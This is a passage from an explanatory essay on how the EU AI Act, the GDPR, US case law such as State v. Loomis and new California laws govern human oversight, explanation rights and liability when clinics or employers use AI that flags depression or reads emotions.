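Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, to ensure that the people who oversee it have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need (quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a paper on hospitals' duties by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). A clinic that gives a nurse four minutes for each appointment, or reprimands him whenever he departs from the software, would find it hard to show that he has either authority or support. In a survey the paper cites, only 26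 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Checking that a clinic has appointed and trained a reviewer is much easier than checking that the reviewer can correct the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, illustrates this with the automation bias in the knee-scan experiment, which a training certificate wouldn't have revealed. An inspector could learn more by testing reviewers on a mix of cases, some where the system's output is known to be wrong and some where it is known to be right.

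Some published guidance gives the wrong date for these duties. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues expected the duties to apply from August 2026, but a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| EU duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
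| California's ban on reading employees' emotions (AB 1883) | 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules on automated discipline and dismissal (SB 947) | 1 July 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, as the European Commission explains in its draft. A private company that buys an emotion-recognition system in November 2027 and never changes it might therefore never have to give its reviewers the powers in Article 14.

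### Who answers for the choice

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that a company may lack the information to give this explanation if its software is built on another company's model.

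The Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, but not Article 86. However, the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. So it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The GDPR already gives a related right when a decision falls under Article 22. An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held (C-203/22) that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or the data-protection authority,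 which decides what the customer may see.

An explanation like this helps people find errors. If a patient learns that an extra hour of sleep a night would have prevented a flag for depression, she can point out that she was working night shifts. But she still doesn't learn why sleep should count as evidence of depression, or how often such flags are right.

American courts have relied more on the judge's reasons. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from his record and an interview. The program had rated Eric Loomis high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of people rather than him.

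The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include a warning to judges about the secret method, the reliance on group data and concerns about unfairness to minorities. In a concurring opinion, the chief justice wrote that judges could "consider" the score but not "rely" on it.

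It is hard to tell whether a judge has kept to this distinction. The trial judge stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people can be wrong about this, as the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment were. A judge who has seen a high score may also give more weight to the other reasons for a long sentence. Requiring independent reasons makes the decision easier to appeal, but it doesn't remove the score's influence. Courts could reduce that influence by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score.

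Clinicians mostly answer for their decisions under the ordinary law of negligence, which asks whether they took reasonable care. It isn't negligent in itself to overrule the software, but following it isn't a complete defence. A nurse who refers a patient because of a flag may still be at fault if he knew that the patient's husband had worn the band. A nurse who overrules a flag may have acted reasonably even if the patient turns out to be ill. Unease alone is a weak defence, as Berz argues for English law, so clinicians who overrule a reading are safer if they record what the patient said and why it outweighed the reading.

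Bauer notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped injured people prove their cases, in February 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, may partly fill the gap. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove.

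This doesn't make manufacturers liable for every wrong reading. A test can miss a quarter of depressed people and still work as its maker described, so an injured patient would have to argue that she was entitled to expect better. Her case would be stronger if the maker had concealed the error rate or had never tested the device on people like her. If a defective reading and a clinician's carelessness both contribute to the harm, the directive doesn't allow the manufacturer to reduce its liability to the patient because of the clinician's part in it.

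### The wristband under these rules

If the clinic is in Vienna, the ban on emotion recognition doesn't stop it from giving the band to a patient, because she is neither its employee nor its student. Putting the same band on the nurse to check him for depression would be illegal according to the 2025 guidelines. In California, AB 1883 would probably forbid this too, although the clinic could argue that depression is a diagnosis and not an "emotional state".

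European officials have left the same question open. According to the European Commission's draft, identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition, but a smartwatch that labels its wearer's moods is a high-risk system. "Probable depressive state" could fit either description. The provider is unlikely to avoid the high-risk rules by calling this a sign of illness, because the draft also lists as high-risk software that sorts patients into stages of disease by how they walk, and the band does something similar with pulse and movement. Software that supports a diagnosis will often be a medical device as well, with high-risk duties that start in August 2028.

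The band's legal category affects the patient's rights. Article 86 covers the uses in Annex III but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If the band counts as emotion recognition or as a system that sorts people by biometric data, the clinic already has to tell her that it is operating. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) explains that this notice must come by the time the person first encounters the system.

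The clinic could also take on the manufacturer's duties without meaning to. If it bought ordinary fitness bands and used their stress scores to look for depression, it might have changed their intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the clinic would then have a provider's duties, including building in human oversight. A vendor can't avoid responsibility by excluding medical use in its terms of service if its advertising encourages that use.

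If a nurse interviews a flagged patient and makes up his own mind, the referral is his decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. If referrals go out automatically unless he cancels them, and he never reviews them, the claim that a human decided is much weaker. Even then, a referral that the patient can decline may not affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

Patients the band clears may have a better claim. If the clinic offers appointments only to those it flags, software alone denies appointments to the 27 depressed people it missed in the earlier example, which could significantly affect their access to care. Because the decision uses health data, the clinic would need either the patients' explicit consent or a law that allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. It would also have to let them ask for a human review, though someone who hears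 only that her result was normal has little reason to ask.

The nurse must be able to reject the flag, and the provider must tell the clinic in its instructions how accurate the system is. The Act doesn't expressly require the clinic to work out how many of the flags on its own patients are correct, but the nurse probably can't interpret a score of 0.74 correctly without knowing that.

Suppose the nurse overrules the flag because the patient's answers are reassuring, as in the earlier calculation. If the patient turns out to be depressed, she may sue him or the clinic. Her illness wouldn't prove that he was negligent, since some depressed patients give reassuring answers. A court would consider whether a reasonable nurse would have asked those questions, believed her answers and accepted the risk that she was depressed anyway. His defense would be much stronger if he had written down her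 answers at the time and told her to come back if she felt worse.

If the clinic were in California, neither of the state's new employment laws would apply to her as a patient, and she would mostly have to rely on malpractice law. If her employer obtained the clinic's software and used a low-mood score to discipline her, both laws could protect her. AB 1883 would probably forbid the employer from using such a tool on her. If the employer claimed a safety reason, SB 947 would still prevent it from relying on the score alone.
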